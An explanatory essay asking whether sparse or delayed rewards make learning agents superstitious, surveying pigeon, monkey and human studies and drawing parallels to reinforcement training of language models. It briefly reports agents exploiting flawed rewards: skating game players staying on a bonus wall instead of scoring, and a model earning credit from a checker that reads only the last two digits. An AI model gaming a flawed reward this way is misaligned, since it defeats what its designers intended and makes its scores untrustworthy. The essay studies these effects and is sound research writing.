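# Do Sparse and Intermittent Rewards Make Learning Agents Superstitious?

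## What counts as a superstition in a learning agent

A learning agent is an animal, person or program that changes its behavior in response to reward. Psychologists and computer scientists call it superstitious when it has learned to repeat an action as if the action earned the reward, although the reward would have come anyway. The laboratory usage goes back to 1948, when Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described hungry birds that circled the cage or swung their heads between meals, even though the food came on a timer regardless of what they did.

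Programs can end up doing much the same. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained a program to play Invest, a small arcade game in which the player gives points to a banker and gets more back after a delay. The quickest banker takes three points and returns five after 30 ticks of the game clock, wherever the player is standing. In all five training runs, the program learned to give this banker points, run to a far corner of the board and wait there until the banker reappeared, then run back and repeat the routine. Some runs used the top corner and others the bottom one. The program would have earned more points by waiting beside the banker, because it could have reinvested sooner. Bontrager and colleagues assume that it wandered to the corner by accident early in training, was there when the points arrived, and kept going there from then on.

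Does reward that comes rarely, late or all at once make habits like this more likely and longer-lasting? The question has some practical importance because developers now train language models on a single score for the final answer, after thousands of words of reasoning. The answer depends largely on which habits count as superstitions.

### How reward trains an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. In each situation the program picks an action, which leads to a new situation and sometimes earns a reward, which is a number. One complete run, such as a game or an attempt at a maths problem, is an episode. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a set of probabilities over the available actions, and training adjusts those probabilities to increase the reward per episode. The online essay *Vestigial reasoning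 in RL* describes this adjustment in deliberately crude terms as running a few episodes, scoring them, and doing more of whatever the high-scoring ones contained. This procedure doesn't determine why an episode went well, so if a successful run included a pointless detour, the detour also becomes a little more probable, and only further experience can remove it.

For a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time, and the situation is the text so far. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. A special end token closes the episode, an automatic checker returns 1 if the text contains a correct final answer and 0 if it does not, and every earlier token gets a reward of 0. This single reward for the result of the whole attempt is called outcome reward, while process reward is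 given for individual steps. Some models also work as agents that browse the web or edit code over many turns. Zhang's survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), treats each turn as one action, but the reward still typically arrives once, at the end.

### When reward depends on the action

In psychology, a reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which actions, or which moments, bring reward. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Schedules* distinguishes continuous reinforcement, where every instance of an action is rewarded, from intermittent (or partial) reinforcement, where only some instances are. Intermittent schedules depend on either the number of actions or the time elapsed, and the required number or time can be fixed or variable. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) covers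 two more schedules, which deliver rewards based on time alone, regardless of what the agent does.

| Schedule | What brings the reward |
|---|---|
| Continuous | Every action |
| Fixed ratio | Every nth action, say every tenth peck |
| Variable ratio | An action after a number of actions that varies around an average |
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time since the last reward |
| Variable interval | The first action after a time that varies around an average |
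| Fixed time | The clock, at equal gaps, whatever the agent does |
| Variable time | The clock, at unequal gaps, whatever the agent does |

A pigeon that does nothing never eats on a fixed-interval schedule, but on a fixed-time schedule it eats as often as a pigeon that pecks all day. Only the two time schedules, fixed-time and variable-time, deliver response-independent reward. Outcome reward is harder to classify. A correct answer is always rewarded, so the reward depends on the attempt as a whole, but it may not depend on a given sentence of the working.

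Contingency puts a number on the dependence. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, use the standard measure:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

This is the chance of reward when the agent acts, less the chance of reward when it does not. When the two chances are equal, ΔP is zero and the contingency is null. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, illustrate this with 40 trials, which one can read as 40 patients and a useless drug:

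| | Recovered | Did not recover | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No drug | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |

Here ΔP is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Yet drug and recovery coincide sixteen times, and anyone who looks only at the top row sees a treatment that works four times out of five. The bottom row shows that recovery is just as common without the drug, but filling in that row requires withholding the drug. People do this less than they should. Chow and colleagues note that people who can choose tend to give the treatment more often than not. The problem is worse for a program whose policy has settled completely on a ritual, because it performs the ritual every time and collects no evidence about what would happen without it.

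### Four explanations for an odd habit

Superstition requires a null contingency, so many strange habits do not qualify. Apparently pointless behavior in a trained agent has at least four possible explanations.

Chance reinforcement occurs when reward happens to follow an irrelevant action and strengthens it. Psychologists call this adventitious reinforcement, a term that Steele (2019) credits to Sidman's work of 1960. It is superstition in the strict sense, and shared rewards make it more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained computer players for a team skating game and gave the whole team the same reward, so a player could be rewarded for a goal it had no part in. They considered their players prone to superstition for this reason, and averaged each update over more play to prevent it. They also blocked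 moves that the game could not carry out at that moment. Such moves have no effect, so any reward that follows them is a coincidence. Before the blocking, training was unstable and could end with players that did nothing. Superstition was the developers' own diagnosis, and they did not count superstitious habits.

In a *spurious correlation*, an action earned reward in training when some cue was present, and the agent keeps taking that action where the cue is irrelevant. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a tag resembling a web-index label in front of factual questions that a web search helps to answer, and left maths questions untagged. After training, they put the same tag on school maths problems. The model ran a search on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. It had not learned the link by chance, because the tag reliably marked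 search questions during training. They formally define the fault as a cue greatly raising the probability of using the tool when the tool brings no gain in reward on the problem at hand.

Sometimes the reward is flawed, and the designers reward the odd behaviour without meaning to. Iskander and colleagues added a small bonus for skating on the arena wall, at most 0.003 for the ball carrier, compared with 2 for every point scored. The players soon unlearned scoring and stayed on the wall, where they got the bonus immediately. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to write a string of twelve digits, but the checker read only the last two, so a wrong string with the right ending earned as much as a correct one. An agent that exploits such a flaw is not mistaken about what earns reward.

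Some actions look idle but have a hidden use. The skating players repeatedly used their Dodge move at the goal line. The move spun a skater from clockwise to anticlockwise more sharply than ordinary steering allowed, which let the team pass its checkpoints faster. The written reasoning of language models may partly belong in this category. *Beyond Semantics* starts from the observation that such text seems to help performance, although nobody is sure how.

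Even the Invest program is not clearly superstitious. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the walk to the corner takes about as long as the banker's delay, so the program could use its position on the board to track the time. If so, the walk doesn't affect the payout but helps the program be ready for it.

We can tell the four apart only by intervening, which means preventing or forcing the action and comparing the reward. Zhang defines the credit due to an action by such a comparison. The agent is restored to exactly the same state, then takes the action in one branch and a substitute in the other. Both branches continue under the same policy and scoring, and the credit is the average difference in reward. Records of past behaviour can't replace this comparison, as a counterexample from Zhang shows. A hidden coin lands heads or tails, the agent acts only on heads, and reward arrives every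 time. Two different situations would produce these same records. If the action earns the reward on heads and would do no harm on tails, its average effect is +1/2. If it has no effect on heads and would destroy the reward on tails, its average effect is −1/2.

It helps to compare two quantities, the reward that training pays and the performance that the designers wanted.

| Explanation | Training reward without the action | Intended performance without the action |
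|---|---|---|
| Chance reinforcement | Same or higher | Same or higher |
| Spurious correlation | Lower where the cue holds good | Same or higher where the cue misleads |
| Flaw in the reward | Lower | Same or higher |
| Hidden use | Lower | Lower |

The test is harder to run than the table suggests. If someone held the Invest program beside the banker, it would still receive the five points. But if it could no longer use its movements to track time, it might respond badly to the points, and its score could drop for that reason alone. Bontrager and colleagues used scores, videos and repeated training but did not try this intervention, so the question remains open.

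Language models raise a similar difficulty. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a model that had learned a hidden rule for approving loans and followed it 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. When Andy Arditi forced it to answer immediately, the figure fell to 73.6%, or 81.3% if the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. The essay attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format. That is plausible, since changing the prompt alone recovered nearly eight points, but the reasoning may also have contributed. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports a gentler test, in which suppressing the internal signal behind "Wait, ..." and similar self-interruptions roughly halved their number but did not change accuracy.

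### Behaviour and belief

Skinner wrote that the pigeon "behaves as if there were a causal relation". The "as if" matters because an agent can perform a useless action without holding any false belief about it, or hold the belief without performing the action. Ingvarsson and Fernandez criticize some studies of human superstition for relying on what people said about their control over events when the claim was about what people did.

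Vaghi and colleagues measured both action and belief. They had 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 27 healthy people press a key for small sums of money, then rate how far pressing caused the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100. In one block the chance of reward was 0.6 per second whether or not they pressed. The patients pressed 0.38 times per second and the healthy group 0.29, although their average ratings were similar, at 8 and 10. Across all the blocks where pressing had no effect, the difference in pressing fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence for a difference was stronger where pressing helped a little (ΔP = 0.3). The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's actions can diverge from what they know than that this happens when the action has no effect at all.

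Whether an agent is superstitious is a question about its behaviour, and what it writes or says about the reward is separate evidence. A language model's written reasoning may not show what it believes. *Do models say what they learn?* cites earlier evidence that this reasoning often omits the factors that drive the decision, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), that the text need not be faithful to what goes on inside the model. An agent can also act against a belief it has stated. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), the agent states its belief in writing before every action, but it needs special training to keep working or commit to an answer as that belief implies.

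### What "sparse" means, and how habits last

Researchers call reward sparse when it is rare, delayed or coarse. Reward is rare in the skating game, where a team has to carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it can score, so beginners seldom see a reward. It is delayed in Invest, where bankers pay after 30, 60 or 90 ticks, which leaves time for many irrelevant actions between the investment and the return. It is coarse when one score covers many actions. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a mathematics competition, and that agents in one software-repair test used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. Common training methods give every token in an attempt the same advantage, a measure of how much better the attempt did than expected, so an idle remark in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the decisive step.

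A reward can easily have one of these properties without the others. A slot machine pays rarely, but it pays at once and for a single pull. A language model that solves nine problems in ten is rewarded often, but the reward is still coarse. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that if all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. A model therefore learns no more from a problem it always solves, despite the frequent reward, than from one it always fails.

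Reward frequency can also have opposite effects on acquiring a habit and keeping it. Skinner found that food every 15 seconds established a ritual much better than food every minute, but once the ritual was established, he could extend the interval to two minutes without weakening it. A habit can also begin as a correct response and persist after it becomes useless. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, rats learned to press a lever for food. When the experimenters made the food independent of pressing, normal rats gradually stopped, while rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex kept pressing at a high rate.

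Written reasoning can also outlast its usefulness. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) tracks models whose reasoning grows longer as they learn a task and then shrinks, until they do as well without it. Any reasoning that remains after that point is vestigial. Removing it from the finished model doesn't change the score, but the same would be true if the reasoning had been a superstition from the start. To tell the two apart, one has to remove the reasoning from a copy of the model saved earlier in training and see whether the score drops.

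## Animals fed regardless of what they do

Skinner kept his pigeons hungry, at three quarters of their normal weight. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds and held it there for five seconds. Six of the eight birds developed a habit so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had noticed little of this behaviour while the birds were getting used to the cage, before the regular feeding began.

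Skinner explained the habits by a feedback loop. A bird happens to be doing something when food appears, and the food makes it do that thing more often. The bird is then more likely to be doing it when food next arrives, which strengthens the habit again. Many repetitions go unrewarded, and some food arrives while the bird is doing something else, but these events weaken the habit less than the rewarded repetitions strengthen it. Only the action's timing matters in this account, so different birds should pick up different habits, as Skinner's birds apparently did.

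### Short gaps and long gaps

The loop works only if the next meal comes soon enough, and Skinner gave two reasons why food every 15 seconds set up rituals better than food every minute. First, pigeons behave alike just after eating. He wrote that of a hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew, nearly all would show a bird close to the hopper, while photographs taken at ten seconds would show birds all over the cage. When food returns quickly, then, the bird is usually doing much the same thing as last time. Second, during a long gap the bird can repeat the behavior more times without food, and each unrewarded repetition weakens the habit a little.

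Once a habit existed, the time between feedings mattered far less. Besides the bird that kept its ritual when fed every two minutes, another was fed every minute for many hours, and its habit gradually changed. It began as a sharp movement of the head to the left, grew into a turn of the whole body with a step or two, and ended as a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner recorded the hops electrically. When he stopped the food altogether, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it went 10 or 15 minutes with hardly a hop.

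This fits poorly with the simple claim that sparse reward causes superstition, because frequent free food created the habits and sparser food only maintained existing ones. But the evidence is thin. Skinner gave no figures for the comparison between 15 seconds and a minute, and the two-minute result and the 10,000 hops come from one bird each. The hops show that a habit can continue long after the food stops, even if the habit never produced any. But Skinner reported no similar test on a bird fed every 15 seconds, so we can't tell whether the one-minute schedule made the habit last. Steele also points out that Skinner's article omits the number of sessions, how he identified responses, and how close in time each response came to the food. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the record of hops is the only quantitative data in the article.

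### What pigeons do while they wait

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, studied the same situation more systematically and for much longer. They gave four pigeons free food, sometimes every 12 seconds and sometimes at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, over 72 to 137 daily sessions per bird. An observer pressed buttons to record when each of 16 kinds of behaviour occurred.

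The birds settled into a fixed order of activities between meals. Early in the interval, they performed what Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, such as turning, flapping their wings or side-stepping along the wall, which differed from bird to bird. They then switched to the terminal response, which on the 12-second schedule began six to eight seconds after the last meal and usually continued until the next. For all four birds, the terminal response ended up being pecking at the wall that held the food opening. Skinner's loop does not easily explain the interim activities, because they rarely coincided with food. Some of the rituals he described may have been interim activities, which Staddon and Simmelhag found more striking to watch than the terminal response, especially early in training.

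Chance reinforcement is even harder to reconcile with how pecking took over. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. Food followed this behaviour more often than any other, so by Skinner's reasoning the behaviour should have grown stronger. Instead it stopped abruptly. Steele describes the clearest case, Bird 49. For seven sessions, it had its head in the opening for more than 90% of the last two seconds before food. In the eighth session it switched to pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session, and it kept pecking for the rest of the schedule.

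Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the birds pecked because food was coming. Food makes pigeons peck, and when meals are regular, the time since the last one signals the next. A lit key can also signal food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key before each delivery of grain, whatever the birds did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, and most of them first did so between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists call this autoshaping. Staddon and Simmelhag cite another experiment in which pigeons kept pecking such a key even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, so reward for pecking cannot explain the behaviour. On the elicited-behaviour explanation, food and signals of food bring out feeding behaviour that the species already has, and the action itself need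 not be rewarded.

Staddon and Simmelhag also made four birds earn their food by pecking a key. Two had previously received free food and two had not, but the sequence of activities looked much the same in all four. The researchers suggested that the requirement mainly determined where a bird pecked, and had less influence on how or how often it pecked.

### Birds that behaved nearly alike

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments to settle the disagreement. In the first, four pigeons received food every 15 seconds in a large chamber, 40 times a day for 20 days. All four behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then returned to the wall around it, where they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched at it, swung their necks and bobbed their heads. One bird often stood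 nearly still beside the wall instead. The behaviour at the wall appeared within the first two sessions. Some birds scratched more and others bobbed more, but nearly all the birds in the study shared the same set of movements.

Similar behavior across birds is evidence against chance reinforcement, which should lead different birds to repeat different actions. The first few meals reinforce whatever each bird happens to be doing, and the loop then magnifies that initial difference. If food were equally likely to follow any of five actions, four birds would all settle on the same one in only 1 of 125 experiments on average. When many birds do the same thing, the cause is probably something they share.

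However, the birds might share only their starting behaviour. Skinner conceded that feeding pigeons every 15 seconds in effect rewards the limited set of things they commonly do 15 seconds after eating. If every bird begins with the same few movements, accidental reinforcement could lead them all to the same habit. Timberlake and Lucas therefore changed the starting behaviour, and then the reward, using four birds in each experiment.

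| What the experimenters did | What chance reinforcement predicts | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn, then gave free food | Food often coincides with the trained act and keeps it going | The trained act declined quickly |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then resumed free food | New accidents produce new habits | They returned to the usual movements at the wall |
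| Gave food for staying close to the hopper for three seconds | Behaviour at the wall increases sharply | It showed no consistent increase |
| Withheld food if the bird was close to the hopper | Behaviour at the wall fails to develop | All four developed it at first; it later declined in three and continued in one |

The last experiment is the strongest evidence, because the birds took up the action even though it lost them food. When they gave it up, they turned to behaviour that Timberlake and Lucas had already seen in birds on free food, rather than to arbitrary new actions. One stood still off to the side, and two mostly circled and bobbed towards the middle of the chamber.

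The table simplifies the results for the trained birds. Pecking fell to zero or close to it, and turning also fell, but not to zero. In *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) noted that behaviour at the feeder wall did not increase in the two birds trained to turn. Timberlake and Lucas had not observed those birds on free food before training them, so it is hard to say how much of the turning was left over from the training.

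If feeding instincts are responsible, changing the feeding situation should change the ritual. When Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, like pigeons looking for scattered grain. Ingvarsson and Fernandez found that ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved similarly to pigeons when given free food, whereas chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging. The pigeons' movements at the wall are less obviously useful for finding food. Timberlake and Lucas thought these movements resembled the begging of young pigeons, but could not confirm it.

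More frequent food seems to produce more of the behaviour. When Timberlake and Lucas shortened the gap between feedings from 15 seconds to 9, three birds spent more of their time making movements at the wall and the fourth pecked more. The shorter gap always came second, so longer exposure may have contributed. The result still agrees with Skinner's observation, though he and Timberlake and Lucas explain it differently.

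### From earned food to free food

Accidental rewards might also maintain a habit that once earned food. To test this, experimenters train a pigeon to peck a key for food on an interval schedule, then deliver food at similar times whether or not it pecks. This setup should favor accidental reinforcement, because the bird is already pecking when the free food begins. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that pecking declined in many of these studies, often to nearly zero. One group tried intervals from 5 to 240 seconds and matched the timing of the free food to that of the earned food, and pecking still declined.

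Eldridge and colleagues describe largely the same literature more favourably to Skinner, saying that the trained response typically continues at a reduced level. In both descriptions, pecking falls, but they differ over how much remains, which probably varied with the training and the apparatus. *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements* (Neuringer, 1970) is among the studies in which more pecking remained. Neuringer rewarded inexperienced pigeons for just three pecks before switching to free food at irregular times, and they kept pecking. Another team repeated the result in 1989.

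Such persistence may have causes other than accidental reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that several of the studies, including Neuringer's, used coloured key lights or flashing overhead lights. A light that precedes food can by itself make a pigeon peck, an effect called autoshaping, so these experiments can't show whether the pecking was a surviving habit or a response to the light. Timberlake and Lucas also suspected that key-pecking is special because it resembles natural feeding. Once a bird has learned it, a bright key and frequent food may be enough to keep it going.

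Eldridge and colleagues avoided the problem by training an action with no visible target. They blackened the heads of three pigeons with shoe polish so that two cameras could track them. At first the birds got free food every 15 seconds, and all three moved back and forth near the feeder, much like the birds of Timberlake and Lucas. The birds then had to earn food by raising their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the chamber, which none had done before training. Finally, the researchers made the food free again for 20 to 33 sessions.

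The trained pattern lasted into the second or third session of free food, then gave way rather abruptly to the old movements near the feeder. Over the following sessions, the birds came to combine the two, heading towards the sphere after a meal and returning to the feeder several seconds before the next one. Two birds did this reliably and the third less so. This is good evidence that an arbitrary habit can at least partly outlive its usefulness. It is weaker evidence for Skinner's loop, because the trained movement persisted in the early part of the gap between meals, when the next meal was furthest off. Eldridge and colleagues suggested that the whole sequence might be a superstitious chain, in which food rewards the last step and the last step maintains the earlier one.

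An animal may also keep a habit that it seems to have lost. In *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, Epstein and Skinner (1980) had hungry pigeons peck at a moving dot that came before food. When they broke the link between dot and food, pecking dropped nearly to zero. When they stopped the food altogether, every bird began pecking again, at nearly 200 pecks a minute. The dot had elicited the pecking in the first place, so the birds had not gone from earned food to free food. Still, a low rate of pecking under free reward does not prove that a bird has lost the tendency to respond.

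Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that the laboratory evidence does not support chance reinforcement as the explanation for how animals behave when food comes regardless of what they do. They find little more support for it in therapy, where practitioners routinely use free rewards to reduce problem behaviour and accidental strengthening seems rare and short-lived. Their more basic objection is that giving rewards regardless of an action can suppress it, even when the action and reward often coincide. Closeness in time is therefore not enough to maintain a habit, though Skinner's explanation depended on it alone.

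### What survives of Skinner's explanation

Chance may matter more at the beginning. In the first three sessions of Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment, the birds repeated activities and varied their order, and three of the four had no single terminal response. Timberlake and Lucas thought that Skinner had probably made most of his observations at this early stage, when birds may differ more from one another. They had no strong evidence that such differences last. They had the impression that behaviour was more variable at first and then converged, whereas accumulating accidents should have made the birds differ more over time.

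Two further observations of Skinner's hopping bird support his side. Its habit drifted from a turn of the head to a hop, as one would expect if food kept reinforcing slightly different versions of the movement. Also, after the hopping had died out a second time and free food resumed, the bird took to walking about the cage and never hopped again. If the hop had been instinctive, it should have come back.

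Both points are weaker than they first appear. Swinging the head and stepping sideways both belong to the set of movements that Timberlake and Lucas saw in nearly all their birds, and walking about was common too, so the bird may have been switching between parts of one repertoire. Retellings of the relearning also tend to omit that Skinner stopped and restarted the food twice, and that the hop came back the first time. Ingvarsson and Fernandez, for example, say that a new behaviour emerged when the food resumed. Timberlake and Lucas stopped and restarted the food only once, and their four birds also went back to what they had done before, so the two results agree on the first restart. The change after Skinner's second restart remains unexplained, and it comes from a single bird.

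Timberlake and Lucas claimed that food produces the basic behaviour and that any effect of accidental reward is secondary. They did not deny that reward can shape these habits. Earlier training changed how much their birds moved about, and withholding food reduced the behaviour at the wall in most of them.

### Monkeys, and learners without instincts

Feeding instincts cannot easily explain a preference among arbitrary pictures. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, showed three monkeys two pictures at a time and rewarded them with drops of water. Some pairs came from a set of five with a hidden ranking, and choosing the higher-ranked picture always brought a reward. Other pairs came from a set with no ranking, and reward was random whichever picture the monkey touched. The monkeys treated the second set as if it had an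 order too, developing consistent preferences that carried over to pairs they had not seen before.

Jin and colleagues then changed the reward probabilities so that favoring some pictures reduced the monkeys' rewards. Choosing a picture was rewarded with probability 0.3 if the monkey had chosen it the last time it appeared, 0.51 if the monkey had passed it over once since choosing it, and about 0.66 after twice, so spreading choices evenly earned the most reward. The preferences weakened but persisted, and in two of the three monkeys they still carried over to new pairs. Rewards also had little influence on the next choice in the unordered set, as the monkeys were equally likely to stay with a picture whether or not it had just been rewarded.

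One possible cause is earlier training. All three monkeys had practised with ordered pictures, one for a month and the others for years, and the task mixed ordered and unordered pairs without signalling which were which. The monkeys may have assumed that every set had a ranking. This assumption would act like a superstition, but the monkeys would have brought it to the task rather than learned it from lucky rewards.

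Jin and colleagues also ran the task on a simple learning program, which kept a running estimate of each picture's value and tended to choose the picture with the higher estimate. When reward was random and preferences did not reduce it, the program formed a ranking about as strong as the monkeys'. The program had no instincts or earlier training, so chance reward was enough to produce a ranking. When preferences did reduce reward, the program formed no ranking. That schedule gave the most reward for neglected pictures, so a learner that followed its rewards would not keep a favourite.

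The pigeon experiments therefore count against Skinner's account of pigeons far more than against the feedback loop itself. In all of them, food both rewarded the birds and set off their feeding behaviour, and no experiment with hungry animals can fully separate these effects. Reward sets off no such behaviour in a program, and the Invest programs that settled in different corners showed some of the variety that Skinner's explanation requires and the pigeons mostly lacked.

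But a learner without instincts can still start with habits. A language model picks them up from text before reward training begins, much as Jin's monkeys arrived expecting an order. If several copies of one model develop the same useless phrase, the similarity is little evidence of the cause, because every copy started with the same habits and chance reward could have strengthened the same one in each. Two methods from Timberlake and Lucas would give better evidence. Researchers can change what the learner tends to do before the free reward begins, or withhold reward whenever the habit appears and see whether it develops anyway.

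## False judgements of control in people and language models

Experiments on people avoid the main difficulty with hungry pigeons, because a point on a counter does not set off feeding behaviour. The difficulty with people is that they make up rules about what they are supposed to do and then follow them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think such rules explain human superstition at least as well as accidental reward does.

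### Useless levers and buttons

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, gave 20 undergraduates three levers and a counter. Points arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, at regular or irregular gaps, and the levers had no effect on when they came. Only three students developed a consistent ritual. The sample is small, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval (about 3% to 38%) is well below the six birds in eight that Skinner reported. The gaps may have been too long for more rituals to form, since short gaps worked best on Skinner's pigeons.

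Useless actions seem to persist more easily when a useful one follows them. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. The first produced rewards on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, and the second never produced any. Most people pressed both. The timer for the first button kept running while they pressed the second, so a reward was often waiting when they switched back. Catania and Cutts concluded that this sequence sustained the useless pressing. When they added a changeover delay, a required minimum time between a press on the second button and a rewarded press on the first, the useless pressing declined or stopped.

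The delay also meant that each detour to the useless second button postponed the next payment, whereas without the delay a detour lost people almost nothing. People may have stopped because pressing now lost them money, and not because the coincidence had gone. Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise a different doubt, that pressing may spread from one button to a similar one without any accidental reward. Some people who had the delay from the start still developed complicated superstitions.

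Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, let people invent their own rituals, with more possibilities than two or three levers offer. In each of 100 rounds, 281 participants typed any sequence they liked on four keys, hoping to find gems. The gems appeared at random, in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of rounds depending on the group. The more common the gems were, the less variety there was in the sequences people tried. People also tended to repeat a sequence more often after a win than after a loss, except in the 90% group, where they repeated about as often either way.

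Repeating a favourite sequence doesn't reduce the reward when all sequences are equally good, so the narrowing is not in itself a mistake. But Lu and colleagues also asked people how much control they felt they had. Felt control rose with the reward rate up to 50% and then levelled off. Half of the participants gave ratings both during and after the game. Among them, expecting more gems predicted feeling more control, which in turn predicted expecting more gems over the next ten rounds.

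### Judging a useless drug

Most research on false beliefs about control uses the contingency-judgement task, which Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) describe in *Illusions of causality*. The participant plays a doctor and sees the records of fictitious patients one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether they recovered. After 20 to 100 patients, usually 40 or 50, the participant rates how well the drug works, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (perfectly). In the active version, the participant decides who gets the drug, but the experimenter has fixed the recoveries in advance. If patients are equally likely to recover with or without the drug, the contingency is null and the right answer is 0.

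Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, replaced the drug with a light and the recovery with an electric shock, so that the story would not suggest that one was meant to produce the other. Their participants watched 32 events:

| | Shock | No shock | Chance of shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 18 | 6 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| Light off | 6 | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

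ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the light does not help predict the shock. People still rated it 56.8 out of 100 on average. In a second experiment, Ng and colleagues used eight events of each kind, so that light and shock each occurred half the time, and the average rating fell to 43.0.

Part of the error comes from the scale. Someone who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average 50, and someone who suspects that the light *prevents* shocks cannot report it. Ng and colleagues gave other participants a scale from −100 to 100, and the averages dropped to 39.3 in the first experiment and 17.0 in the second. The illusion is therefore real but smaller than in most published results, because most experiments have used the one-sided scale.

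People can also estimate frequencies almost correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. In the second experiment, participants estimated that 100 observations with the light on would bring 53 shocks and 100 with it off would bring 47, when the correct figure was 50 for both. Ng and colleagues suggest that people go wrong partly when they combine the two figures into a judgement about cause. In the first experiment, the estimates were further apart, at 71.5 with the light on and 44.8 with it off. Only the light-off estimate was badly wrong, and participants had seen just eight events of that kind.

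### Frequent success and frequent action

The outcome-density effect is people's tendency to think they have more control over an outcome the more often it occurs. Matute and colleagues review many experiments in which a desired outcome occurs either 75% or 25% of the time, regardless of what the person does. The illusion of control is consistently stronger at 75%. One of the classic studies is Alloy and Abramson's *Judgment of contingency in depressed and nondepressed students* (1979), which also found that depressed people were better at recognizing their lack of control.

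The effect can be large. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) asked 99 men to light a bulb by choosing between two buttons, neither of which affected it. On a scale of 0 to 100, men whose bulb lit 75% of the time rated their control about 30 points higher than men whose bulb lit 25% of the time.

Coincidences probably explain much of this. If a light is on for 24 of 32 events, it coincides with a shock 18 times when shocks occur 75% of the time, but only six times when they occur 25% of the time. ΔP is zero either way, but people give extra weight to the cases where cause and outcome occur together. False beliefs are therefore more likely when success is frequent than when it is rare, just as they were more likely with short gaps between meals in Skinner's work.

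Acting frequently also strengthens false judgements of control. At the same recovery rate, people judge a useless drug more effective if 75% of patients take it than if 25% do, especially when recovery is common. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which each person who gave out the drug had a partner who only watched the same sequence of patients. Both believed in the drug about equally. In a follow-up, the experimenters gave some participants a small supply of the drug and others a large one, and the size of the supply affected ratings more than whether participants treated patients or observed. People who act may be more superstitious than onlookers mainly because they act so often.

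This may also help explain why depressed people judge control more accurately. Matute and colleagues found that depressed people act less, so they see more of what happens when they do nothing. Drawbacks to acting can have the same effect. Participants whose useless drug always caused side effects gave it to fewer patients and believed in it less than participants whose drug caused none.

Someone who acts every time, like a program that always performs its ritual, never learns how often success comes without the action. Someone who acts nearly every time gets little evidence about this. Suppose 75% of patients recover with or without a drug, and a doctor withholds it from only four. The chance that at most two of the four recover, which would make the drug look effective, is 26%. With 20 untreated patients, the chance that at most half recover is about 1.4%.

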